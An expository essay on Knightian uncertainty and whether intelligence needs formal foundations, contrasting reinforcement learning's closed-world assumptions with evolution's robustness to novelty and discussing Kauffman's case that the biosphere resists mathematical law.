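# Evolution's robustness to novelty and the debate over whether intelligence needs formal foundations

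## What formalisation means, and what cannot be given a probability

Living things often cope with conditions that none of their ancestors met. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels crossed from Europe to the Great Lakes of North America in the ballast tanks of ships. They spread quickly and outcompeted native species, although the evolutionary process that shaped them had no definition of the problem of surviving in an American lake. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) takes cases like this as evidence that machine learning has a blind spot for the unforeseen. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs improve through data or trial instead of following hand-written rules. Other researchers answer that mathematics can describe the unforeseen too, or that intelligence has a mathematical theory which no one has yet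 completed. Still others care mainly about proving that powerful systems are safe, and hold that such proofs need formal foundations even if evolution did not.

All of them use the word "formal", and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

### Four meanings of "formal"

To formalise something is to express it in mathematical terms exact enough that conclusions follow by calculation or proof. In arguments about intelligence, the word covers four different things:

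- A formal description is a mathematical account of a process, whether or not the process makes any use of it. Astronomers have equations for the orbit of Mars, and Mars does not solve them.
- A formal problem statement is a mathematical definition of a task, from which designers derive a learning method.
- A formal mechanism is explicit logic, probability or proof that a system itself computes with when it acts.
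- A formal guarantee is a proof that a system will behave within stated bounds, given stated assumptions.

A system can have one of these and lack the others. Take an old-fashioned thermostat, in which a strip of two bonded metals bends as it warms and breaks an electrical contact. Say that it switches a heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21. An engineer can describe the room with one equation:

dT/dt = −k(T − T_out) + h·u

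Here T is the temperature of the room, T_out the temperature outside, k the rate at which heat leaks away and h the warming that the heater supplies per hour, while u is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. If the switch acts without delay, the engineer can prove that a room which starts between 19 and 21 degrees stays there, provided that T_out is at most 21 and that T_out + h/k, the temperature the room would approach if the heater never went off, is at least 19. When it is 0 degrees outside, k is 0.1 per hour and h is 3 degrees per hour, that temperature is 30 degrees, so the conditions hold. If someone then opens a window and k triples, the room drifts toward 10 degrees even with the heater running. The proof is still correct, but it assumed that the window was shut. The thermostat therefore has a formal description and a formal guarantee but no formal mechanism, because its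 metal strip bends without calculating anything.

A chess program is close to the reverse. The rules of chess define the task completely, specifying every legal position, every legal move and the three possible results. A program such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also follows explicit rules as it plays, searching through millions of continuations and scoring the positions it reaches. It has a formal problem statement and a formal mechanism, but no guarantee of finding the best move, because there are far too many possible games for any computer to search them all.

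The mussels are a third case. Ecologists can write equations that formally describe how a population spreads through a chain of lakes. But no one supplied a problem statement, and no one has proved that the mussels will survive in the next lake.

Much of the disagreement about evolution and intelligence comes from switching between these meanings. Evolution plainly succeeded "without formalism" if that means no one gave it a problem statement. This does not rule out a mathematical description of evolution, and pointing to the equations of population genetics does not refute the claim about problem statements. The same confusion affects debates about safety. Someone can demand a formal guarantee for an AI system without wanting the system to reason in explicit logic, which the thermostat does not do either.

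### Risk and uncertainty

Economists had a similar argument a century ago, over whether every uncertain matter can have a probability, and people debating machine learning have borrowed their vocabulary. The economists' argument began when Frank Knight (1921) asked, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, why real firms regularly make profits and losses even though, in the theory of perfect competition, rivalry between firms pushes prices down to costs and leaves no profit.

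Chance alone could not be the answer, because when the odds are known, grouping cases together removes the uncertainty. A nearly constant proportion of bottles burst when champagne is made, so the producer treats the loss as a fixed cost and passes it on to the buyer. No one can tell which building will burn down, but an insurer who covers a great many buildings can turn the risk of fire into a regular charge.

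Knight therefore separated the ways in which people arrive at a probability. Anyone can work out that a perfect die has one chance in six of landing on a six, without throwing it. He called this *a priori* probability. An insurer cannot calculate the chance of a fire this way and has to count past fires, which gives a statistical probability. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory weighs the figures as well as he can and makes an estimate. His situation is so nearly unique that there is no group of similar cases from which to count how often such estimates are wrong. Knight used "risk" for the die and the fires, and "uncertainty" for the factory. Economists now use "Knightian uncertainty" to mean uncertainty for which no one can give a well-founded probability.

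Knight drew the line less sharply than many later writers have. He allowed for every gradation between the insured house and the unique decision. He conceded that one could count the proportion of factory extensions that had paid off, although he found it hard to imagine anyone acting on the figure. One could also look at how often the same man's judgments had been right. Gerrard (2022), in *The Road Less Travelled*, therefore reads Knight's kinds of probability as a continuum, from cases that are all alike to a case that is like no other. Gerrard also reports Runde's correction that *a priori* probability requires equally likely outcomes as well as similar cases. The throws of a loaded die are as alike as those of a fair one, but only repeated throwing reveals the loaded die's odds.

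John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* in the same year as Knight's book. He approached the subject through logic and wanted to know how far one can reason soundly from partial knowledge. He stated his view of uncertainty most plainly in a 1937 article, which the economist John Kay sets beside Knight's view in *Radical uncertainty*. Keynes's examples of uncertain matters were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. He wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability for these: "We simply do not know." He did not count roulette as uncertain, and he considered the weather only moderately so. His views are similar to Knight's, but Gerrard concludes that the two cannot be merged into a single theory because they differ too much over what it means to have confidence in a judgment.

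### Friedman's denial

By the time Keynes wrote that article, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy had already developed a different view, that a probability is a degree of personal belief, revealed by the bets a person will accept. Suppose someone puts the chance of a war next year at 60 per cent and the chance of no war also at 60 per cent. He should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if war comes, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. Together the tickets cost him $1.20 and pay $1 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a "Dutch book", and Ramsey argued that anyone whose choices do not fit a consistent set of probabilities is vulnerable to one. From the 1940s John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern, Leonard Savage and Milton Friedman developed these ideas into an axiomatic theory of rational choice.

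In a passage that Kay quotes, Friedman wrote that he did not use Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty because he did not believe it valid. He wrote, "We may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event." Friedman was claiming that economists can model people's choices this way, not that people actually have such numbers in their heads. On Kay's account, modern portfolio theory and much of macroeconomics depend on this assumption.

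Kay, who wrote a book on the subject with Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, replies that rational people do not bet on most things. Someone who neither knows nor cares which horse will win the Ascot Gold Cup can decline every wager, and no bookmaker will profit from that ignorance. This is fair, but it works better for horse races than for factories. The manufacturer who leaves his factory as it is has also made a choice, and he will live with the result. Ramsey's argument applies again in such cases, because declining is itself a bet.

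LeRoy and Singell claimed in 1987 that Knight too thought people act as if they had subjective probabilities, and Kay treats this claim as a rewriting of history. Knight's text gives it more support than Kay allows. Knight wrote that a businessman is likely to estimate the probability that his own estimate is correct, and that in a single isolated decision, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct. He denied that the number measures anything objective, because there is no body of similar cases to base it on. Friedman's claim is about how people choose and Knight's distinction is about the evidence for the odds, so a person can consistently accept a good part of both.

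Some statisticians think even the evidence matters less than Knight supposed. Powers (2010), in *Presbyter takes Knight*, modelled an insurer facing a major, unprecedented change in how liability claims are settled. He used Bayesian methods, in which a forecaster starts from stated degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in. He found that these methods still allow forecasts and decisions unless the set of possible outcomes is "nonmeasurable", meaning that mathematicians cannot consistently assign probabilities to its parts. He concluded that only highly abstract modelling needs the distinction between risk and uncertainty. However, his calculation presupposes a set of possible outcomes, and for some events no one can specify that set.

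### Known and unknown unknowns

Kay and King use the example of the wheel. No one could discuss the probability of inventing it before it was invented, and afterwards its invention was no longer uncertain. "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel", they write, in a passage that Lehman and colleagues quote. Kay writes in a 2016 *Financial Times* column that Friedman in 1976 would not have understood a description of a smartphone, let alone been able to estimate the chance that anyone would make or buy one.

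A known unknown is a possibility that someone has listed without knowing how it will turn out, such as the next throw of a die. An unknown unknown is a possibility that the person, or the designer of a system, has not conceived of. These terms correspond only roughly to Knight's risk and uncertainty, though writers often match them that way, because a known unknown can also be a case of Knightian uncertainty. Keynes's European war was a familiar possibility, but he thought no one could calculate its probability. Kay says the same of the coronavirus pandemic. He and King had warned in their book of an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist, but he sees no sense in asking what the probability was of an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019. Knight's main example, the factory, is also a known unknown with no calculable probability. He mentioned unknown unknowns only briefly, when he completed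 his list of factors by adding occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that one could hardly call them errors of judgment.

The example of the wheel also does not settle whether mathematics can handle the unforeseen. Someone hauling stones in prehistory could have said that people would probably find an easier way to move them within a thousand years, and put a number on it, without having any idea of a wheel. But no one could have assigned odds to the wheel itself or prepared for it. Economists have since built formal models of ambiguous odds and even of unawareness.

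### The terms of machine learning

Machine learning has its own terms for familiar and unfamiliar situations. Suppose that engineers train a delivery robot's vision system on ten thousand photographs of pavements, all taken on dry summer days. The training distribution is the range of situations those photographs are drawn from, some common and some rare. Standard theory treats the photographs as independent and identically distributed, which means that they all come from the same distribution and none affects another. A photograph of a snowy pavement is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the training data. It need not be an unknown unknown, because the engineers know that snow exists even though none appears in the training photographs.

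A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing evidence. Knight discussed a man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls but not how many of each, and who has to bet as though the chances were equal. Suppose he considers only two hypotheses, that three-quarters of the balls are red or that one-quarter are, and gives each a prior of 0.5. If he then draws a red ball, the probability that the urn is mostly red rises to (0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25), which is 0.75. Further draws would change this probability again, but they can only shift probability between the two hypotheses he started with.

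Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, usually formalise a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of passing from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each step. For example, the delivery robot might work in a town of nine squares, three by three, with the depot in the bottom left corner and the customer in the top right. The states are the nine squares, and the actions are moves north, south, east and west. A move succeeds nine times in ten, except from the centre square, where a puddle reduces the chance to one in two. When a move fails, the wheels slip and the robot stays where it is. The robot loses 1 point for every attempted move and gains 20 for making the delivery, which ends the task. "Markov" means that the probabilities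 of what happens next depend only on the present square and the chosen move, not on how the robot got there.

A solution to an MDP is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Let V be the expected total reward from a dry square next to the customer. Each attempt to move loses the robot 1 point. With probability 0.9 it succeeds and gains 20 points, and with probability 0.1 it slips and stays on a square still worth V. So V = −1 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × V, which gives about 18.9. Repeating this calculation square by square, working back from the customer, ranks the routes. Both routes take four successful moves. Going round the edge takes about 4.4 attempts on average, for an expected total of 15.6, while cutting through the puddle takes about 5.3, for 14.7, so the best policy keeps to the edge. In tasks with no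 natural end, designers usually shrink later rewards by a fixed factor per step so that the total stays finite. A learning program finds a good policy without being given the odds of slipping, by trying moves and recording the rewards.

The nine-square town is a closed world, meaning that its possible situations are fixed in advance. The robot's wheels sometimes slip, but they do so at fixed odds, which is risk in Knight's sense. In an open world, new kinds of situation keep appearing. For example, a street market might open across two of the squares on Saturdays, or the customer might ask the robot to leave the parcel with a neighbour, and the list of states and actions includes neither.

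## The argument that evolution handles the unforeseen without a formalism

The delivery robot's engineers could add the Saturday market to their list of states once they learned of it, but the list would still lack whatever new thing turned up in the town a year later. In a January 2025 paper, Lehman and colleagues argue that general intelligence requires coping with such novelties, and that machine learning largely overlooks this ability because its formal problem statements exclude it. They base their case on a comparison of reinforcement learning and biological evolution.

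Lehman and colleagues argue that some ways of acting are more fragile than others, even when events have no calculable probability. A sceptic could accept that such events exist but doubt that they matter to a designer, because if no one can say anything about what is coming, perhaps no way of preparing for it is better than any other. Lehman and colleagues' claim answers this doubt. For example, an airliner that carries spare fuel costs slightly more to fly on a normal day, but it can cope with a closed runway, a storm or trouble that no planner listed. They also borrow "antifragile" from the writer Nassim Taleb, who uses it for systems that grow stronger after shocks and gives evolution as a prototype.

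### Four interlocking factors

Evolution works with very little information. Mutations arise without regard to what would help the organism, and the only feedback is whether the altered line persists. Yet the results can look like planning. Some cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years. Because these numbers are prime, predators with shorter life cycles have trouble synchronizing with them. A predator with a three-year cycle would meet every emergence of a 15-year cicada, but only every third emergence of a 17-year one. Some pine cones stay shut until a fire has passed, then drop their seeds on ground the fire has cleared of competitors.

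Lehman and colleagues attribute the robustness of evolved organisms to four factors that work together. One is that evolution filters lineages by whether they persist over long periods, not just by whether they succeed in present conditions. A lineage that flourishes for ten thousand generations but then dies out in a drought does not pass this filter.

A filter needs variety to work on, and diversification supplies it. Organisms that find an unused way of making a living escape some of their competitors and predators, so life tends to spread into new niches. As a result, many different ways of surviving exist at any moment, and a shock that ruins some of them usually spares others.

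Organisms also create new situations for one another, so evolution produces both diverse bets and surprises that test them. A rabbit's surroundings are largely other living things, such as grasses, foxes and parasites, which are all evolving too. No rabbit could anticipate every adaptation they will acquire.

The last factor is an open-ended search space. Mutation can change any part of an organism, including the layout of its brain, how it learns and how its embryo develops. Engineers normally fix the layout and training method of a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, before training it. Training then adjusts only the strengths of the connections. Lehman and colleagues give fear as an example of what this rules out. A frightened mammal can react to a few crude visual features with less neural processing than usual, because speed matters more than precision. A typical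 network performs the same computation for every input.

The four factors are a hypothesis. Lehman and colleagues did not test whether removing one of them reduces robustness, and they know of no one who has checked whether simulated worlds of evolving creatures produce robustness to the unforeseen.

### The genome as a hypothesis

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to tests that could prove it false. Lehman and colleagues compare evolution to science as Popper described it. Scientists propose many rival hypotheses, and experiments eliminate some of them. Francesco Redi's experiments on insects, for example, gave evidence against the theory that living things arise spontaneously from dead matter. Lehman and colleagues treat a genome as a hypothesis about how an organism and its descendants can persist. Death without descendants refutes the hypothesis, and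 even very long survival doesn't prove it. Trilobites, a group of armoured sea animals, prospered for more than 200 million years before they declined under predation from better-adapted animals, such as early jawed fish, and finally died out.

Evolution also prepares organisms for novelty within their own lifetimes. A toad tries to eat small moving things and avoids large moving ones. It will sometimes miss a meal by following this rule, but the rule requires no list of predators and works against many that no toad has met. Mammals are prone to false alarms for a similar reason, since fleeing from a shadow is far less harmful than ignoring a leopard.

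A genome is also a bet on what its lineage can become, because it makes some changes easy to reach by mutation and others very hard. Some mutations give a person six working fingers on each hand, because the developmental programme that builds fingers can build one more. If every finger needed its own design, a sixth would have to evolve from scratch. Insects have an external skeleton, which limits how large their descendants can grow. Biologists call a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable variation "evolvability". Selection can act on this too, because a lineage whose mutations seldom produce useful traits has fewer ways to adapt when conditions change.

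The comparison with science is limited. Researchers design an experiment to separate two hypotheses, and they can usually say afterwards which assumption failed. Extinction does not show why a species failed, and, as Lehman and colleagues acknowledge, it eliminates the unlucky as well as the badly adapted. A well-adapted species that lives on a single volcanic island may still vanish in an eruption. Lehman and colleagues are therefore making a statistical claim that, over enough time and enough lineages, extinction tends to favour relatively robust organisms.

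### Diversify-and-filter against anticipate-and-train

They call evolution's strategy diversify-and-filter. Evolution keeps many different solutions, and later, unplanned events eliminate the weak ones. They contrast this with anticipate-and-train, their term for the usual practice in machine learning. Developers collect the situations they expect, train one system on them and deploy it. When it fails, they gather the failures and train it again, which is another round of anticipation.

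For the delivery robot, anticipate-and-train means photographing more pavements, this time with snow and roadworks, and retraining the single vision system on the larger collection. Under diversify-and-filter, the company would run many robots that find their way by different methods, such as sight, maps or following the kerb, and keep those that still worked as the town changed. Nobody would have to guess the changes, but the company would have to accept that some robots fail, just as evolution eliminates solutions through the deaths of organisms.

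In training, a system also practises a large batch of anticipated situations repeatedly until it has a good policy for them, whereas an evolving lineage meets qualitatively new challenges one after another and, if it survives, carries forward whatever helped it. Lehman and colleagues think that an agent that lived through such a sequence could get better at recognising situations it isn't prepared for, a skill it has little chance to learn by practising on a fixed set. As a sign of the difference, they wrote that sending a self-driving car trained only in the United States straight onto British roads still seemed exceedingly ambitious in early 2025, although human drivers do it on holiday.

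### The charges against reinforcement learning

Lehman and colleagues chose reinforcement learning as their main target because it is the branch of machine learning most relevant to acting in an unknown world. They do not deny its successes, but they argue that its many small, convenient assumptions together amount to assuming a world without unknown unknowns.

The most basic assumption in most formulations of the problem is that the agent will work in the same, unchanging world it trains in. A policy that suits the nine-square town perfectly may then fail in a town with a tenth square. Engineers often respond by randomly varying features of the training world, such as the friction of the pavement or the position of the puddle. The robot learns to cope with the kinds of variation the engineers thought to include.

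A second assumption concerns the future. The usual objective is to maximise the expected value of the discounted return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … = Σ γᵗRₜ₊₁, summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

R₁ is the reward after the first step, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of its weight, or about 0.004 per cent. A disaster that loses a million points 1,000 steps from now therefore counts about as much as losing 43 points immediately. If the robot makes ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes.

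Designers can raise γ. At 0.999 the same reward keeps about 37 per cent of its weight, but learning is slower because the return depends on many more chance events and it is harder to tell which action led to which result. Other methods maximise the average reward per step and need no discount, but their theory often assumes that the agent can never make an irrecoverable mistake, and a robot can make one by driving into a canal. Evolution has no such fixed horizon. A way of life can prove fatal to a lineage millions of years after it first appeared. The criticism is correct about the discounted objective, but it does not apply to every formal problem statement. The delivery task in the nine-square town has no discount, because it ends with the delivery.

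Another difficulty is that most reinforcement learning divides experience into episodes, each with a start and a finish, and treats them as independent. Suppose the robot gains a second per delivery by taking corners hard. The extra wear on its motors is negligible within one episode, and the next episode begins with the motors as good as new. A real robot keeps the same motors for years, so the wear adds up. Nature has no such clean breaks either, since a beaver's dam outlasts the beaver and a well-fed mother gives her young a better start.

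Many learning programs also mix old and new experience without recording when each piece occurred. A rare catastrophe among thousands of ordinary examples can then have little effect on what the program learns, whereas a child learns to avoid a hot stove after touching it once.

Lehman and colleagues next object to expected value as a measure of success. They imagine two taxi services that both take 40 minutes on average, but one varies by up to 5 minutes either way and the other by up to 20. A passenger whose train leaves in 50 minutes should strongly prefer the first, because the second could take 60. A program that loses one point per minute of travel has the same expected reward with either. The designer could add a penalty for missing the train, and expected value would then separate the two taxis, but only because the designer had thought of the train. Researchers in safe reinforcement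 learning have methods that penalise variation or prepare for the worst case. Lehman and colleagues answer that these methods usually measure variation within a fixed set of training environments. The resulting agent is careful about the kinds of uncertainty covered in training and may be overconfident about everything else.

Companies deploy many copies of the same policy, so many can fail at once, a risk that no single agent faces in training. If each of 1,000 self-driving cars has one chance in 1,000 of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, about one car fails per day, and the odds against ten failing on the same day are roughly ten million to one. If instead every car fails in the same rare weather, and that weather comes one day in 1,000, the average is still one failure per day, but all 1,000 cars fail on the same day. An ecosystem of many different species is less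 exposed to such simultaneous failures. Small errors can also build up over many steps. A program that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 200 steps without an error only about 13 per cent of the time.

The remaining criticism concerns neural networks, which turn observations into actions in most current systems. A network returns some answer for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training. Lehman and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that decides which mushrooms to eat. It has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap, and it correctly classifies every variety it has encountered. When it finds a new variety with measurements similar to those of familiar mushrooms, the network classifies it as it would those mushrooms. A sensible forager would leave the new variety alone, because eating it could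 be fatal and skipping a meal does little harm.

Lehman and colleagues doubt that adding a component to estimate the network's uncertainty would be enough, because the estimate may miss small differences in the input that can matter enormously. Even a correct warning does not settle what to do, since a starving forager might be right to try a small piece anyway.

This criticism differs from the ones about fixed worlds and discounts because an MDP does not require a neural network. An agent built in some other way could face the same formal problem and not eat the mushroom. The same goes for their complaint that the learning algorithm stays fixed. When researchers found that a popular method overestimated the value of its actions, they devised a corrected version, which the program could not have done itself. Lehman and colleagues observe that even admirers of the "bitter lesson", the view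 that general methods which learn from data beat hand-built knowledge, still build the learning algorithm by hand.

### Moving the burden to the experimenter

Researchers in reinforcement learning know that the plain MDP is unrealistic and have proposed many extensions. A bounded-parameter MDP, for example, replaces exact probabilities with ranges, so the engineers might say that the robot's wheels slip between 5 and 20 per cent of the time. Robust reinforcement learning trains an agent to do well even if rewards, movements or observations depart from the model by a stated amount. Lehman and colleagues find these methods useful in a closed world, but they object that someone must still say in numbers what may change and by how much. An encounter with a street market can't be described as a higher rate of slipping. They also doubt that the zebra mussel succeeds because it tolerates a certain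 level of noise in its senses.

Meta-learning, or "learning how to learn", looks more promising. It trains an agent on many tasks so that it can master a new one quickly. Suppose the engineers train the robot in a thousand different simulated towns. After enough training, its best strategy is to make a few exploratory moves, work out which kind of town it is in, and carry out a solution it practised long ago. The robot adapts only among the kinds of town it already knows. If none of the thousand towns had trams, nothing in the objective requires it to be able to learn about them. The world is still closed, because the engineers now choose the range of towns instead of the individual situations.

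This resembles Friedman's picture of choice, in which a person has a probability for every conceivable event and can blame only himself when something surprises him. In machine learning, however, Lehman and colleagues write that the blame falls on the experimenter who failed to foresee the event when designing the training environment.

Some methods address unknown unknowns more directly. In open-world recognition, a program tries to detect when an object belongs to none of its categories. This is a start, in their view, but a robot that detects something strange must still choose whether to stop, turn back or ask for help. A few months after their paper, *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) proposed an MDP that grows as the agent becomes aware of new states.

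Large language models, networks trained to continue text, are the hardest case for this part of the argument. They give useful answers to a great many questions that no one listed in advance. Lehman and colleagues grant this and attribute it to the enormous breadth of the training text and the networks' surprising ability to generalise. They also grant that the models can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, which they describe as a form of meta-learning that emerged without a specified range of tasks. They add that the training text contains human reasoning and discussions of uncertainty, probably including Knight's own work, and that a model might absorb some of it. They still expected the models to remain fragile in situations with little precedent in the text, though they called the failures of current models a moving target.

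One of their worries is how developers refine these models. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. A truly original solution may be unlike anything in the second network's training data, so it could score badly even if it is correct. Lehman and colleagues suggest testing whether such networks recognise answers that are both correct and unusually creative.

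### Critics who want more theory

Some researchers who are dissatisfied with the MDP still want more formal theory. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024), which Lehman and colleagues cite, makes a criticism from within the field that overlaps with theirs. Every MDP has at least one best policy that involves no randomness, so researchers easily come to think of learning as a search that can stop once the agent finds such a policy. Abel and colleagues would rather study agents that keep improving. They also point out that the field has a standard mathematical model of the environment but none of the agent, and they propose developing one, with axioms and, if possible, general laws.

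They recommended treating learning as adaptation but did not define adaptation. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, draw a definition from evolution and take up the argument of Lehman and colleagues in doing so. Hamidi and Deacon propose that adaptation works through two processes. Optimisation deals with known unknowns by improving a solution to a known problem, while open-ended search for novelty deals with unknown unknowns by producing new kinds of solution and even new goals.

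The immune system, which they discuss as a case of learning without a brain, works by selection within a single lifetime. The body shuffles segments of DNA in a partly random way to make a vast variety of immune cells before it encounters the germs they will fight. Cells that happen to bind to an invader multiply, so a person's immune system can come to recognise a substance that neither the person nor any of their ancestors had encountered before.

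Hamidi and Deacon do not think evolution explains everything about agents. Selection can start only once something already copies itself with variation, so the origin of such copying needs its own explanation. They look for it in thermodynamics and want the resulting account of agents to be formally grounded. Someone can therefore accept nearly all of the case against the MDP and still expect mathematics to supply what is missing.

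### What Lehman and colleagues infer

Lehman and colleagues say explicitly that they are not promoting evolutionary algorithms, programs that keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the best with small changes and repeat. Most such programs search for the best solution to one fixed problem, and because every candidate competes with every other, the population soon becomes nearly uniform. They lack most of what the four factors describe, and much of the criticism of reinforcement learning applies equally to them.

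Lehman and colleagues suggest several ways to revise formalisms rather than abandon them. Developers could train competing models on text in the order people wrote it, so that the models would encounter cultural changes as they happened. Theorists could define exactly what makes one situation qualitatively different from another, or restate meta-learning so that it requires graceful handling of tasks outside the training range. As a nearer-term experiment, Lehman and colleagues propose training many different policies for ordinary conditions, then discarding those that fail on rare test cases written by people or a language model. Writing these cases still requires anticipating unusual situations, but the cases are used to eliminate policies rather than train them.

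They argue that if no one can formalise Knightian uncertainty, machine learning is likely to miss it, because researchers organise the field's branches around formal problem statements. Progress might then come from relying less on such statements, which they think is arguably already happening with large language models. Their example is evolution, which used no formalisms yet produced organisms much more robust to the unforeseen than anything in machine learning. They conclude that formalisms cannot be logically necessary for that robustness.

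From this, Lehman and colleagues conclude that it is "conceivable" that a critical facet of intelligence "potentially lies beyond precise formalization". This is much weaker than a claim of impossibility, and they do not claim to have settled whether mathematics can describe such robustness. They admit that the idea may seem unlikely or unsatisfying, but say that it "at least bears consideration", since no one has proved the assumption that formalisation must lie at the core of machine learning. They present their thesis as a challenge to reinforcement learning researchers and look forward to any advances that come from disproving it.

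## Whether evolution itself can be captured in a formal model

Lehman and colleagues did not claim to know whether mathematics can describe the robustness of living things. Longo, Montévil and the biologist Stuart Kauffman had already given a firmer answer in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012). They argue that no law of the kind physicists use determines the course of evolution, and that no one could ever write one. Their claim concerns formal description as well as problem statements. On this view, biologists can never have equations for the biosphere like those astronomers have for the orbit of Mars.

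### From a screwdriver to the biosphere

A physicist modeling billiards first defines what can happen. Every ball has a position and a momentum, and the set of all possible combinations is the game's "phase space". The cushions are its boundary conditions. The path of every ball can then be deduced from the laws of motion and the starting positions, and Longo and colleagues call such a path "entailed". Random events can be modeled this way too if their possible outcomes are known in advance, as with the six faces of a die.

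Kauffman and Roli (2021) argue in *The World Is Not a Theorem* that living things use their parts in ways that do not fit a formal model. They illustrate this with a screwdriver. People use it to drive screws, open paint cans, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. Someone could also tie it to a stick to spear fish, or rent out the spear for 5 per cent of the catch. Nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection in 1265, and nobody knows what people will do with one in a thousand years. The number of uses is therefore indefinite. The uses also have no natural order, and one does not follow from another. Nobody can deduce from an engine block's use as a paperweight that its corners will crack coconuts.

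Evolution is full of such changes of use. Feathers kept animals warm before they helped any to fly, and bones from the jaws of early vertebrates became the bones of the middle ear. Biologists call this exaptation. Kauffman's favourite example is the swim bladder, a sac that lets a fish hover without sinking or rising. He and his colleagues say it evolved from the lungs of lungfish after water got into some of them, because a sac holding both air and water could control buoyancy. Once fish had swim bladders, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live only inside them. Selection had favoured the bladder because it helped fish to float, and the home for worms was a by-product. Longo and colleagues say that the bladder "enables" the worm without causing it.

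The argument is that nobody can state the phase space of evolution in advance, because selection acts on what an organism's parts do for its survival, and nobody can list everything those parts might come to do. As Kauffman and Roli put it, "we do not even know what can happen." Without a phase space, there are no variables to put into equations of motion. Even someone who had the equations could not solve them, because the niches that serve as boundary conditions are unknown until something lives in them. Longo and colleagues ask whether anyone could name every exaptation open to humans over the next three million years. Nobody could, or would know when the list was complete.

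A formal model can handle a phase space that grows. Physicists who study gases sometimes let the number of particles vary, and each extra particle adds six dimensions to the space, three for position and three for momentum. Longo and colleagues answer that the extra particles are of known kinds, so only their number is uncertain, whereas the swim bladder was a new kind of thing when it appeared.

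Sheer size doesn't rule out a formal model either. A protein made of 200 amino acids, each of 20 types, can take 20²⁰⁰ forms, or about 10²⁶⁰. Kauffman and Roli imagine all 10⁸⁰ particles in the universe each making one such protein every 10⁻⁴³ seconds, and calculate that making every form once would take 10³⁷ times the age of the universe. (Their own inputs give about 10¹²⁰ times.) By either figure, nearly all of these proteins will never exist. But we can still describe the whole set as all strings of 200 letters from an alphabet of 20. Kauffman and Roli accept that size alone would only limit what a computer could explore. Their argument depends on the uses of things, for which they think there is no such alphabet.

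### The argument against set theory

Kauffman and Roli then apply their argument to set theory, on which nearly all of modern mathematics can be built. One of its axioms states that two sets are the same if and only if they have the same members. No one can prove what all the uses of a screwdriver are, so no one can prove whether they are the same as the uses of an engine block. Kauffman and Roli infer that the axiom fails for uses that have yet to emerge, and that numbers, equations and probabilities fail with it. The first draft of *The world is not a theorem* (2021) claimed that such opportunities escape all mathematical formalisation. The published version restricts the claim to mathematics based on sets, suggests that someone might invent another kind, and accepts that existing organisms can be modelled. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) repeats the claim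 about sets, and *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics in the Biological Sciences* (Garte, Marshall and Kauffman, 2025) uses it to help explain why precise mathematical laws have been hard to find in biology.

This is the weakest part of the case. The axiom defines when two sets are identical, but it does not require that anyone can list their members or check whether they match. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop, so no program can list all the programs that run forever. Those programs still form a set, and mathematicians prove theorems about it.

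Kauffman and Roli answer examples of this sort by arguing that a program is a string of symbols from a known alphabet, and a use that does not yet exist has no symbol. That is a better argument, but part of what it describes is ordinary vagueness. Nobody can say how many uses a screwdriver has, because it is unclear, for example, whether opening a tin of varnish is a different use from opening a tin of paint. Clouds are also hard to count, since one shades into the next, but meteorologists avoid the difficulty by calculating temperature, pressure and moisture instead. Biologists could do something similar if they had quantities that describe evolution without a list of uses.

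### What population models leave out

They do have such quantities, and have used them for about a century. Population geneticists usually ignore what a trait is for and record only how it affects the number of offspring. Their simplest model of selection is the replicator equation, which in its generation-by-generation form is:

pᵢ′ = pᵢ wᵢ / w̄

Here pᵢ is variant i's share of the population, pᵢ′ is its share in the next generation, wᵢ is its fitness (its average number of surviving offspring), and w̄ is the average fitness of the population. Suppose variant A makes up 0.9 of a population and has a fitness of 1, while variant B makes up 0.1 and has a fitness of 3. The average fitness is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. In the next generation A's share is 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75 and B's is 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25, and one generation later both shares are 0.5.

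Bayes' rule, used earlier for the bets on Knight's urn, has exactly the same form. Suppose a forecaster gives two hypotheses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, then sees evidence that is three times as likely under the second. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and dividing by the total gives 0.75 and 0.25. A variant's share of the population corresponds to the prior, and its fitness corresponds to the likelihood. Marc Harper set out this correspondence in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009). The correspondence gives some mathematical support to Lehman and colleagues' comparison of a genome to a hypothesis, although no population calculates with Bayes' rule.

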